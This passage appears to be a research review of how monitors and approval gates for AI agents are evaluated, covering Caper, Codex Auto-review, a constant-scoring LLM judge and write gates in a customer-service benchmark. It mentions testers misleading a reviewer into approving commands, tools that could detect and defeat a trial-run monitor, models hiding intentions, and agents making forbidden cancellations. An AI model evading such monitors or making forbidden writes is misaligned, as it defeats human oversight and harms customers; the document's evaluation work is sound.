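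Wu and colleagues' own gate, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace, records what it does and shows the record to a model, which decides whether to keep the result. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of their harmless twins, for a J of 0.83. Without the record, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins, which suggests that it blocked more readily but could not tell the two kinds of task apart. The comparison also supports the unreadable-prompt explanation of human approvals, since a person looking at the same two commands could not tell them apart either. However, Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the test, and their tasks hide exactly the information that Caper reveals. They acknowledge that a tool able to detect the trial run could defeat Caper.

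### Auto-review and its 99% approval rate

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate at the edge of its sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't, by default, use the network or write elsewhere. Actions the sandbox allows run without review. For anything else, Codex asks for permission, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent can answer these requests in place of the user. Unlike auto mode's classifier, this reviewer usually sees the output of tools and can run read-only checks, so it has more evidence but is also more exposed to hostile text.

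Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

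An approval rate of 99% looks alarmingly close to a constant answer, but it can't show by itself whether the gate has collapsed. The formula that Collot and colleagues use for the share of responses a judge reports as bad also gives a gate's rejection rate:

rejection rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate

This is one equation with three unknowns on the right. In OpenAI's snapshot the rejection rate is 7/720, or 0.97%, and very different gates would produce it:

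| Base rate | Catch rate | False-block rate | Rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08% | 90.3% | 0% | 0.97% | 0.90 |
| 0.5% | 90.3% | 0.52% | 0.97% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.49% | 0.97% | 0.10 |
| any | 0.97% | 0.97% | 0.97% | 0 |

All four gates have the same approval rate. The gate in the first row is excellent. The gate in the third row approves about 32 of the 36 bad requests among the 720 it receives. The gate in the last row denies requests at random.

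A catch rate measured on other data puts an upper limit on the base rate. Because the false-block rate can't be negative, the base rate can be at most the rejection rate divided by the catch rate. If the 90.3% from the synthetic cases carried over to real requests, at most 1.08% of requests could be bad, or about 8 of the 720. That would be reassuring, and it is plausible for OpenAI's own engineers, but it depends entirely on the catch rate carrying over. Auto mode caught 94.3% of synthetic attempts to leak data but only 83% of the real overeager actions. If Auto-review's catch rate on real requests were as low as the 29.7% that Ji and colleagues measured for auto mode, up to 3.3% of requests could be bad, and the reviewer would be approving most of them. For people, the limit is nearly useless, because a 3% rejection rate and a 13.6% catch rate would allow up to 22% of prompts to be dangerous.

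The same equation casts doubt on a claim in Anthropic's August post. About 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial by auto mode, which the post calls "evidence it's doing real work". But Anthropic itself estimates that auto mode falsely blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions that reach the classifier has a 10% chance of at least one false denial. The denials may be useful, but the share of sessions that include one can't show whether they are.

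The sandbox handles 92.8% of actions itself, which can raise the base rate of bad actions at the gate up to fourteenfold if most bad actions need to cross the boundary. The approval rate doesn't show this effect either. OpenAI accordingly advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before they change the reviewer. However, harmful actions within the sandbox go unreviewed, as file edits do in auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they say the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

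### When "good" means that a user approved

Another weakness of the 99.1% figure is that its reference label is the user's own approval. Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved and counted how often the reviewer approved them too. This is a reasonable measure of inconvenience, because it estimates how often the reviewer would block something the user was willing to allow. It is a much weaker measure of correctness, because a gate that accepted everything would score 100%.

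If people approve most dangerous requests, their approvals do little to separate good from bad. Suppose that 1% of requests are bad and that users reject 13.6% of the bad ones and 3% of the good ones, as in Anthropic's figures. Of the requests they approve, 0.89% will still be bad. A reviewer that denied 90.3% of those and never blocked a good request would approve 99.2% of the requests users approved, almost exactly the rate OpenAI measured. Every denial in this example is correct, but the comparison with users would count each one as a mistake. The 0.9% of approved requests that Auto-review denied could therefore be mostly false blocks or mostly good catches. Someone would have to examine the denied requests to find out, but there would be only about nine per thousand.

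Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the problem elsewhere in the same post, where they list users who approve commands without understanding the consequences as one reason for building Auto-review. Training a model on such approvals would be worse than using them for measurement, because a model that learned to predict the user's click would learn to approve nearly everything.

Denials make somewhat better labels than approvals, because rejecting a prompt usually takes a deliberate choice. But relying on denials creates the same selection problem as Anthropic's 52 cases, which include only dangers that someone or something noticed. Planting bad cases avoids both the unreliable labels and the selection problem, and developers of software gates do the same with deliberate faults. However, it is difficult to make the planted cases resemble real ones.

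A gate's catch rate depends on whose labels the evaluator uses, because even careful reviewers disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) and judge 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so a gate can't match all three reviewers. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

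A user's approval can also make an action acceptable. Whether an assistant may spend $12 on travel insurance depends largely on whether the user wants it to, whereas deleting a shared database is harmful even if the user approves it. One of Yan's seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't asked for the call, so it counted as bad, but 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed it. They may have been careless or thought the call was a good idea. Excluding that action raises the 34 reviewers' catch rate from 59.6% to 67.6%.

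## An LLM judge that returned the same score whatever it was shown

Wang and Qi work at Uniphore, an enterprise software company whose platform repairs its own agents. One kind of repair fine-tunes a small model on records of an agent's past work. An LLM judge first scores the training set for diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform rejects a set that scores too low. Uniphore had treated this gate as working because it always returned a score.

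The platform builds each training set from a few seed tasks. The gate's prompt instructs the judge to reward breadth (many different seed tasks) and penalise imbalance (a few seed tasks supplying most of the examples). The prompt also includes the imbalance as a number, so the judge only has to take it into account.

### 0.250 in all 40 runs

Wang and Qi set the imbalance of each training set by hand, kept the number and quality of the examples fixed, and sent the sets to the gate. They tested the production judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They also varied the prompt, the imbalance, the number of seed tasks and the agent, using four versions of the prompt, four levels of imbalance, 3 to 12 seed tasks, and two agents, one with four tools and one with six. They ran 172 of the possible combinations ten times each, and 1,718 of the 1,720 calls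 returned a score.

These are the production judge's average scores for the four-tool agent. Each column heading gives the share of examples that came from the most common seed task. Where a heading has two figures, the first is for three seed tasks.

| Seed tasks | Prompt | 33% / 17% | 50% | 67% | 83% / 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Production | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Imbalance deleted | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
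| 3 | Numeric rule | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 6 | Production | 0.938 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| 6 | Imbalance deleted | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.891 | 0.832 |
| 6 | Numeric rule | 0.919 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

With the production prompt and three seed tasks, the gate returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. With six seed tasks, the same judge and prompt gave lower scores as the imbalance grew. The gate's score was therefore constant only in some configurations, and only for one of the two properties it was supposed to judge. A log that mixed training sets of both sizes would have shown plenty of variation.

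This gate is constant, but it is probably not a case of base-rate collapse, as there is no sign that the judge had learned the most common answer from lopsided traffic. Wang and Qi conclude that a gate can look healthy "while approving anything", but 0.250 is a low score. If the platform's cutoff was higher, this gate rejected every training set with three seed tasks, including the balanced ones.

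Deterministic decoding doesn't explain the identical scores. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer each time it reads the same text, which could explain ten identical scores for one training set but not identical scores for four different ones. The judges also weren't decoding this way, because their scores varied from run to run in 98 of the 172 settings under the same default sampling.

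Nine of 37 configurations collapsed fully, giving the same score at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used Haiku, the smallest of the three judges, but so did 33 of the 37. If collapse were random across configurations, all nine cases would fall on Haiku about 31% of the time, and Wang and Qi's two-sided test gives p = 0.55. The nine probably include a control. The sizes of the test batches imply that two of the 37 configurations had all the imbalance information deleted, and the table shows that one of those two scored 0.250 at all four levels.

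The better evidence is a comparison in which all three judges received identical inputs. With three seed tasks, Haiku's score stayed flat while the scores of both larger judges changed with the imbalance (p < 10⁻¹¹ for each). The inputs therefore contained enough information for a judge to respond to, and Haiku did not use it.

This doesn't show that small judges are generally prone to collapse. With the six-tool agent, Haiku tracked imbalance perfectly at three seed tasks and collapsed at four, five and eight, which nobody would have guessed from the size of the model. Haiku also did well in a different test by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, who edited scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence allowed. Haiku changed its verdict on 56% of these edits, the most of seven judges, whose average was 32%. (The other six were also fairly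 small models.)

### Deleting the signal

Wang and Qi propose two acceptance tests for gates. In the first, "delete the signal", the tester takes a real input to the gate and removes the property the gate is supposed to judge. Here that means deleting every mention of imbalance, so that the prompt is the same whatever the true figure is. Changing "83%" to a neutral value isn't enough, because the new number could still affect the score. The tester then runs the original and edited versions equally often and compares their scores. If the scores are the same, the gate is ignoring the property. Uniphore's gate failed with three seed tasks, where both versions scored 0.250. With six, deleting the signal raised the score of the most imbalanced set from 0.371 to 0.832. The test took 40 calls.

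A big advantage of this test is that it needs no reference labels. Youden's J and MCC require someone to know which training sets are bad, while this test only requires knowing what the gate is supposed to read. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) uses production outcomes to find gates that never fire or always fire, so it doesn't even require editing the input. But that method could easily have missed Uniphore's collapse, because the gate's scores varied between training sets of different sizes.

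Passing the test proves much less than failing it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports an experiment in which judges checked answers without seeing the source material. When the judges also lost sight of the question, the share of correct answers they flagged fell from 54% to 20%, and their balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. A judge like this would pass a test that deleted the question, because its output changes, even though the question had been making its verdicts worse. (The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not account for the whole effect.)

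Chen and colleagues therefore measure both invariance, the share of harmless edits after which a judge keeps its verdict, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. A constant judge has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, but its verdicts don't reflect the merits of the case either. Deleting the signal tests only sensitivity, so it makes sense to add an edit that should leave the score unchanged, such as reordering the examples.

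A gate that depends on the right signal may still miss new forms of it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a set of detectors for plausible-looking failures in an agent's output. Each of six known failures got through when the relevant detector was switched off, so every detector was needed. But the detectors caught none of four other failures, which were of kinds they had not been built to detect.

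### Checking that settings took effect

The second test concerns the request that a platform sends to its judge. The tester lists every setting the gate relies on, such as a fixed output format. For each one, the tester sends an input that the judge would answer differently if the setting were ignored, and looks at whether the answer changes. Three of Uniphore's settings failed:

- The provider's interface rejected requests that both forced the judge to use its scoring tool and turned on extended reasoning.
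- Uniphore's own gateway, which passes requests to the provider, dropped the required output format without reporting an error.
- The judge models rejected any attempt to set the temperature, which controls how random their output is.

The gateway's failure is the most worrying of the three because it was the only silent one. Wang and Qi don't claim that any of these faults caused the constant 0.250, so the test is best seen as a guard against a separate kind of gate failure. They ran it on 13 August 2026 with one provider and one gateway, and warn that both change.

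Input can go missing in the same way. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) examines a case in which a judge received records of an agent's work that lacked tool calls. The files' hashes (short codes for detecting altered data) matched because the calls were already missing when the hashes were computed or compared. Restoring the calls removed most of one difference the evaluation had found.

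### Replacing a vague instruction with a number

The repair was one sentence in the prompt, which told the judge to score at most 0.10 if the largest seed task supplied more than 50% of the examples. The gate did so in all 16 settings above that limit. On identical inputs, it scored 0.10 or less in 30 of 30 runs with the new wording and in 0 of 30 with the old. The judge was still Haiku, so the small model could already read the number but had failed to act on a general request to penalise imbalance.

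The original gate's scores on three seed tasks were all equal, so no change of cutoff could have fixed it. The gate was uninformative by that standard, but a new prompt for the same model was enough to fix it.

The repaired gate is still crude. With three seed tasks, it gives a score of about 0.25 to sets below the limit and 0.10 to sets above it, and it scores shares of 67% and 83% almost the same. If the platform's cutoff is above 0.25, the gate rejects all these sets, as it may have done before the repair. The prompt already contains the imbalance as a number, so one line of code could apply the same limit without a language model.

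### Verifier strength on 80 airline attempts

To measure how often a gate is right, which neither acceptance test does, Wang and Qi define verifier strength as the MCC between the gate's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. The diversity gate had no such reference, so they used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. An agent attempted 20 airline tasks four times each, and several verifiers graded the same attempts. The reference was almost entirely a program that checks whether the database ended in the right state. It failed 42 of the 80 attempts and passed 38.

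The published rates determine the verifiers' counts. The action matcher, which compares the agent's actions with a reference list, applied to only 72 attempts.

| Verifier | Bad attempts rejected | Good attempts rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 38 of 42 | 8 of 38 | 0.70 |
| Action matcher | 30 of 38 | 4 of 34 | 0.67 |
| Accept everything | 0 of 42 | 0 of 38 | 0 |

The judge and the action matcher have almost the same MCC, but the judge accepted 4 bad attempts and rejected 8 good ones, while the matcher accepted 8 bad attempts and rejected 4 good ones. On a platform that changes its own agents, a false acceptance can give customers a worse agent, while a false rejection only misses an improvement. Wang and Qi therefore recommend limiting the false-accept rate as well as measuring MCC. The MCC must still be above 0, because a gate that rejects everything would also meet the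 false-accept limit. They add that 20 tasks are too few to show that the judge and the matcher really differ.

The near tie also depends on the unusually high base rate of bad attempts, which was more than half. If only 2% of attempts were bad and both verifiers kept the same catch and false-block rates, the judge's MCC would be about 0.23 and the matcher's about 0.28.

### Twelve errors on three tasks

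The judge's four false acceptances were all on one task and its eight false rejections were all on two others, so it misjudged every attempt at those three tasks. Running them another hundred times would probably produce hundreds more errors but almost no new information about how the judge handles other tasks.

If each task has k attempts, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is r, then n attempts are worth roughly

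n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. When r is 0, all 80 attempts count. When r is 1, they are worth 20, one for each task, which matches the point in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that a perfectly correlated group counts as a single observation. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot, at which 80 attempts would be worth about 33.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average pass rate into the randomness of repeated attempts and the variation between tasks. More attempts reduce the randomness, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty from variation between tasks, because even exact pass rates for every task in a benchmark would leave uncertainty about tasks outside it.

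Wang and Qi allow for this by resampling whole tasks to calculate confidence intervals. Their 95% interval for the judge's MCC runs from 0.36 to 1.00, so the judge could be nearly perfect or much weaker. Treating the 80 attempts as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.86, about half as wide.

Results from different gates can also rest on the same evidence. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), three gates each corrected one wrong answer and spoiled no right ones. Only two distinct tasks had triggered any of the gates, and the paper calls the result "one event counted three ways".

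### Why 59 bad tasks

Suppose a platform wants to claim that its gate accepts at most 5% of bad tasks. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in n independent bad tasks would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59. With no false acceptances, the platform therefore needs at least 59 bad tasks to support the claim at 95% confidence.

Fewer error-free trials support a weaker claim. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a fault detector on fault-free data and saw no false detections in 20 components, which put an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. They simulated 3,456,000 episodes but based the limit on the 20 components because the episodes were not independent. By the same calculation, a limit of 1% requires 299 independent trials without an error, the figure Kaur (2026) gives for safety tests of models in *What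 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

The 5% claim requires 59 tasks with no false acceptances, or 93 if there is one. Wang and Qi's judge already has one, and its 42 bad attempts amount to only 10 or 11 tasks at four attempts each. Wang and Qi counted tasks and put the upper limit on its false-accept rate near 37%, whereas counting attempts would have suggested 20%.

Only bad tasks count towards the 59. About half the attempts at the airline tasks fail, so a tester would need roughly 112 of those tasks to find 59 bad ones. At a base rate of 2%, the tester would need about 2,950, so most developers would have to collect or plant bad cases. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks represent the ones the gate will check in use, which a larger sample can't guarantee.

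### Weaker verifiers and worse changes

Low strength should matter because a weak verifier approves worse changes. Wang and Qi tested this with eight versions of the airline agent's prompt. They could create a verifier of any strength by flipping a chosen share of the reference verdicts at random. Each verifier picked the version it scored highest on the training tasks. Wang and Qi then calculated the regret, which is the test-task pass rate of the version a perfect verifier would have picked minus that of the chosen version.

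| Verdicts flipped | MCC | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.067 |

The trend is in the expected direction but not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.23). Wang and Qi estimate that confirming it would take about 220 test tasks, eleven times as many as they had. They found no trend in the benchmark's retail tasks.

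The versions were also too similar for the choice to matter much. A perfect verifier's pick was only 6.9 percentage points better than the average version. A difference of that size is hard to detect on this benchmark. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports running an unchanged retail system twice, three days apart. The average success rate didn't change, but the 95% interval for the change was about 7 points either way.

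The experiment may understate the damage from a real judge with the same MCC, even at 0.70, where the table shows regret close to zero. The experiment simulates errors as random flips, which largely cancel out when a verifier averages over 60 attempts per version. The real judge's errors don't cancel out, because it makes the same mistake on every attempt at a task.

The results also don't provide a minimum strength that other platforms could adopt. Regret began to rise when the MCC fell below 0.41 with 60 attempts per version, 0.56 with 30 and 0.49 with 15. Wang and Qi recommend that each platform decide how much regret it can tolerate, measure how regret varies with strength on its own candidate changes, and choose the lowest strength at which the upper confidence limit on regret is still tolerable.

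### Strength counts as unmeasured after a change

On Uniphore's platform, a change may go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and the verifier's measured strength is high enough. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, within normal variation. When the researchers hid the old prompt and had a model write a reversal of the change, the share of tasks on which the agent's outcomes matched the original was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain.

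Undoing a change, even perfectly, does not reverse what the agent did in the meantime. While they were live, three approved changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks went from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so the average pass rate barely moved and would not have alerted anyone.

If the verifier's strength is unknown, the platform can't determine whether the change is worse, so it refuses the change. It records this separately from a rejection, which means that the change looks worse. The record lists what is missing so a person can see why the change is waiting.

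A measured strength applies only to a verifier with the model, prompt and settings used in the measurement. If any of these changes, the platform treats the strength as unmeasured and refuses again until someone repeats the measurement. This is strict, but Haiku collapsed at some numbers of seed tasks and not others, which shows how poorly results carry over from one setup to another. Repeating the measurement needn't take much work. Wang and Qi suggest labelling a balanced set of cases once and having each new version of the verifier grade the same set.

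Their own case suggests that the rule should go further. Between three seed tasks and six, the judge, prompt and settings stayed the same, and only the training set changed. A platform that remeasured its gate only after changing it would have missed this. Zhu and Chang discard the old reference measurements and compute new ones when the incoming data shifts, which would cover such cases.

The rule also sends every refused change to a person, without requiring anyone to measure how well that person reviews changes. Uniphore requires a person's sign-off for all changes to model weights. If the reviewers are no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, a refusal may replace an unmeasured judge with a person who misses most dangerous changes.

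## Judges and write gates in a customer-service benchmark

The agents in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Wang and Qi measured their verifiers, read and change a database. Each agent gets a written policy to follow, but the airline tools will carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. In one airline task, a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

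*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scores episodes like this one in four ways. State-based scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database with the correct one, so it fails the episode. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and passes the episode. A second version of the judge also reads the policy. The fourth evaluator, a short program, checks only whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) and whether one took place. It fails the episode because the agent made a forbidden write, meaning a write in a task where it should have refused.

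All four evaluators grade finished episodes, so none of them could have stopped the cancellation. But a company has no record of the correct final database for its real customers, and may rely on a judge to assess whether an agent is fit for release.

Im ran 90 airline and retail tasks 24 times each, using two agent models and four gate settings, which produced 2,160 episodes. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of these episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 episodes and settled the final labels together.

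### Consistent verdicts that were nearly all "pass"

When the judge graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdict matched state-based scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The published counts determine all four cells:

| | State-based scoring: fail | State-based scoring: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| Judge: pass | 929 | 1,136 | 2,065 |
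| Total | 1,007 | 1,153 | 2,160 |

The judge read the conversations and passed 95.6% of episodes. It agreed with state-based scoring on 56.2% of episodes, compared with 53.4% for a gate that passed everything. Measured against state-based scoring, its catch rate was 7.7% and its false-block rate was 1.5%, for a J of 0.06. Its MCC was about 0.15, whereas Wang and Qi's judge reached 0.70 on other airline attempts.

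A gate can be consistent, giving the same verdict whenever it sees the same input, without discriminating between good and bad inputs. A constant gate is perfectly consistent. Even two sets of random verdicts that each failed about 5% of episodes would agree about 90% of the time. The judge's 98.2% agreement shows that it failed mostly the same episodes each time, but not that they were the right ones. It also means that taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts would not help much, because random variation accounts for very little of the disagreement.

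Other studies have also found that consistent judges can be inaccurate or biased. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two judges score the same material repeatedly. They gave identical scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but their scores matched human ratings less closely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that highly consistent judges often had a strong bias towards answers in a particular position. For every model, raw agreement with the reference was also 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance. The gap is even larger for Im's judge, which had 56.2% raw agreement but a Cohen's kappa of 0.07.

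State-based scoring failed 9 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect, so some of the judge's 929 apparent misses may have been good episodes. The human labels provide a better test of the judge.

### Stricter with the policy, but no more discriminating

The annotators found that the agent had made the wrong decision about writing to the database in 53 of the 120 episodes, including 11 in which it made a forbidden write. In most of the others, it failed to make a required write or made one with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Im gave the episodes to three judge models, each with and without the policy. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a newer reasoning model than the other two. The J values below are calculated from the published counts, using the 55 fully correct episodes for the false-block rate.

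| Evaluator | Forbidden writes failed (of 11) | All wrong write decisions failed (of 53) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) | J, forbidden writes | J, all wrong write decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
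| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Two-fact program | 11 | 24 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| State-based scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Given the policy and the whole conversation, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 forbidden writes and all 55 correct episodes, as a gate that accepts everything would. It was not quite a constant gate, since it rejected 7 of the other bad episodes. It had also passed all 11 forbidden writes in the main experiment, where it saw shortened transcripts. Because it still passed them with the full text, missing text doesn't explain the result.

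The policy had the opposite effect on Sol. Without it, Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes and failed 11 of the 55 correct episodes. With it, Sol caught every forbidden write but failed 40 correct episodes. J hardly changed on these two groups, and it fell from 0.44 to 0.23 on all 53 wrong write decisions, so looking only at the forbidden writes would give the false impression that the policy had fixed the judge.

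Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions like these, offers a way to separate strictness from discrimination. It assumes that the judge's suspicion follows one bell curve for good episodes and another, equally wide, for bad ones, and that the judge fails any episode above its threshold. The distance between the two curves measures discrimination:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

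Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. On the 53 bad and 55 correct episodes, Sol's d′ was 1.20 without the policy and 1.17 with it, which is consistent with the policy making Sol stricter but no better at telling bad episodes from correct ones. J fell because Sol became too strict, failing 17 more bad episodes but also 29 more correct ones. Loosening the threshold would presumably return Sol's performance to about what it was without the policy.

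The samples are so small that Sol's 5 catches in 11 give a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 72%, and the rise in J from 0.25 to 0.27 is not meaningful. Im chose the 120 episodes partly for how the evaluators disagreed on them, so these rates don't describe the whole benchmark. After weighting to correct for this, Sol agreed with the annotators on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 73.7% of the time without the policy and 58.0% with it, a statistically significant drop. Its agreement on write decisions fell from 67.3% to 55.7%, just short of significance. The good and bad episodes also differ in ways other than permission. Testing the same operation with and without permission avoids this problem.

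The definition of forbidden writes guaranteed the two-fact program's perfect score on them. Im counted an episode in this group if the annotators called the write decision wrong and a write had occurred where the task expected none. The program checks exactly the second condition, so it could not have missed any. It caught 24 of all 53 wrong decisions, ten fewer than Sol without the policy, because it can't tell whether an expected write had the right content. Its advantage is that it failed only 2 correct episodes. To use it outside a benchmark, a company would have to specify in advance which requests should lead to a write.

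### The "always compliant" baseline

On policy compliance, answering "compliant" every time agreed with the annotators on 68.8% of episodes, after weighting. All four evaluators did worse, agreeing with them on 59.5% to 67.2%. Sol with the policy agreed with them on 46.0%.

The evaluators' verdicts may still contain some information about compliance, since an informative evaluator can be less accurate than a constant one, as Gate B was. The labels are also weaker for compliance. The two annotators initially agreed on 65.0% of episodes, and on 74.2% after they adopted a narrower definition of compliance. But both also began answering "compliant" more often, so their agreement beyond chance did not improve (kappa went from 0.32 to 0.31). Im therefore doesn't rank the evaluators on compliance.

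The annotators agreed with each other more on the other two questions, where the baseline is also easier to beat. A constant "yes" matched their labels on 56.8% of episodes for handling the request and 55.6% for write decisions. State-based scoring matched 81.8% and 75.8%, but the original GPT-4.1-mini judge matched only 58.4% and 57.5%, barely more than the constant "yes".

### Agreeableness in 14 judges

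Models other than GPT-4.1-mini also tend to pass bad work, and they do so outside customer service. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 14 models and called it "agreeableness bias". The models first wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback written by six of the models, which took more than 200 hours of work.

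Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges still looked accurate. The J and accuracy figures below are calculated from the published rates. The second row shows a judge that accepts exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejects exactly 25% of invalid feedback.

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback rejected | J | Accuracy |
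|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 92.5% |
| At the limits | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 | 81.5% |
| 14 judges, any 4 can veto | 95.5% | 30.9% | 0.26 | 90.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback of any judge, but also the most valid feedback. Its d′ is 1.07, compared with 1.08 for the judge at the limits, so it may simply have been stricter than the others, as Sol was with the policy. Its J is still higher, because the lenient judges' thresholds were so far towards "accept" that being stricter raised the rejection rate more for invalid feedback than for valid feedback. Greater strictness raised J for Gemini and lowered it for Sol, even though d′ barely differs within either comparison.

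Combining judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%. The 14 judges unanimously accepted about a quarter of the invalid items, so no veto rule could catch those.

Jain and colleagues also estimated each judge's error rates from labelled data and used them to correct the judges' estimates of the share of valid feedback from a new model. With labelled feedback from five models, the largest error fell to 1.2 percentage points. This correction reverses the calculation that Collot and colleagues used to show how a judge shrinks differences between models. It is useful for comparing models but not for running a gate, because correcting an average doesn't identify which items are bad.

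### Two false rejections caused by missing evidence

Im also tested gates that check a write before it happens. In the first gated setting, a verifier (again GPT-4.1-mini) checks each write, but the system only logs its objections and lets the write go ahead. In the second, the agent receives the objection and can revise the write up to twice, after which the last version goes ahead regardless. Only the third setting can block a write, by ending the episode if the verifier still objects. The first two are therefore not full gates, because they always let a write through in the end.

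Without a gate, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). Almost all were in the airline tasks (58 of 300 episodes, compared with 2 of 240 in retail), probably because the airline policy has many more conditions under which the agent must refuse. None of the gates reduced forbidden writes significantly. For airline tasks with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, 11 pairs of episodes had a forbidden write only without the gate, and 4 had one only with the blocking gate. With GPT-4.1, there were 9 pairs of each kind. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, at least for the weaker agent.

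In retail, the blocking gate may have done harm. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, it was associated with 17 write outcomes changing from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The difference was not significant after correction for eight tests (p = 0.24), but it led Im to examine individual episodes.

In one case, the customer asked for a legitimate change to a pending order. The verifier rejected the write five times, repeatedly on the grounds that the order's pending status "is not confirmed by the conversation", and the gate then blocked the write and ended the episode. The status was at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, but the verifier's input kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In the other case, the verifier normally received the last 20 messages, but the system cut them to 8 because they were too long. The dropped messages included the customer's proof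 of identity. The verifier objected three times, twice because its input showed no authentication, and the agent gave up on a legitimate cancellation and return.

From the shortened input, the verifier couldn't distinguish this customer from one who had never been authenticated, just as a gate given only the command couldn't distinguish Wu and colleagues' harmful tools from their harmless ones. A more lenient threshold would have let the legitimate request through, but also the same request from an impostor. The remedy is to include in the gate's input whether the customer has been authenticated.

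Wang and Qi's deletion test could find this fault only if the tester deleted the authentication from the original conversation and the verdict stayed the same. The shortened version has no authentication to delete.

Lost text probably affected other retail episodes, because 59.4% of retail tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of airline ones. But Im traced the cause in only two episodes and did not rerun the experiment with a repaired verifier, so it is unknown how much of the harm came from lost text. The material prepared for the human annotators had a similar fault, which an audit caught before they started labelling.

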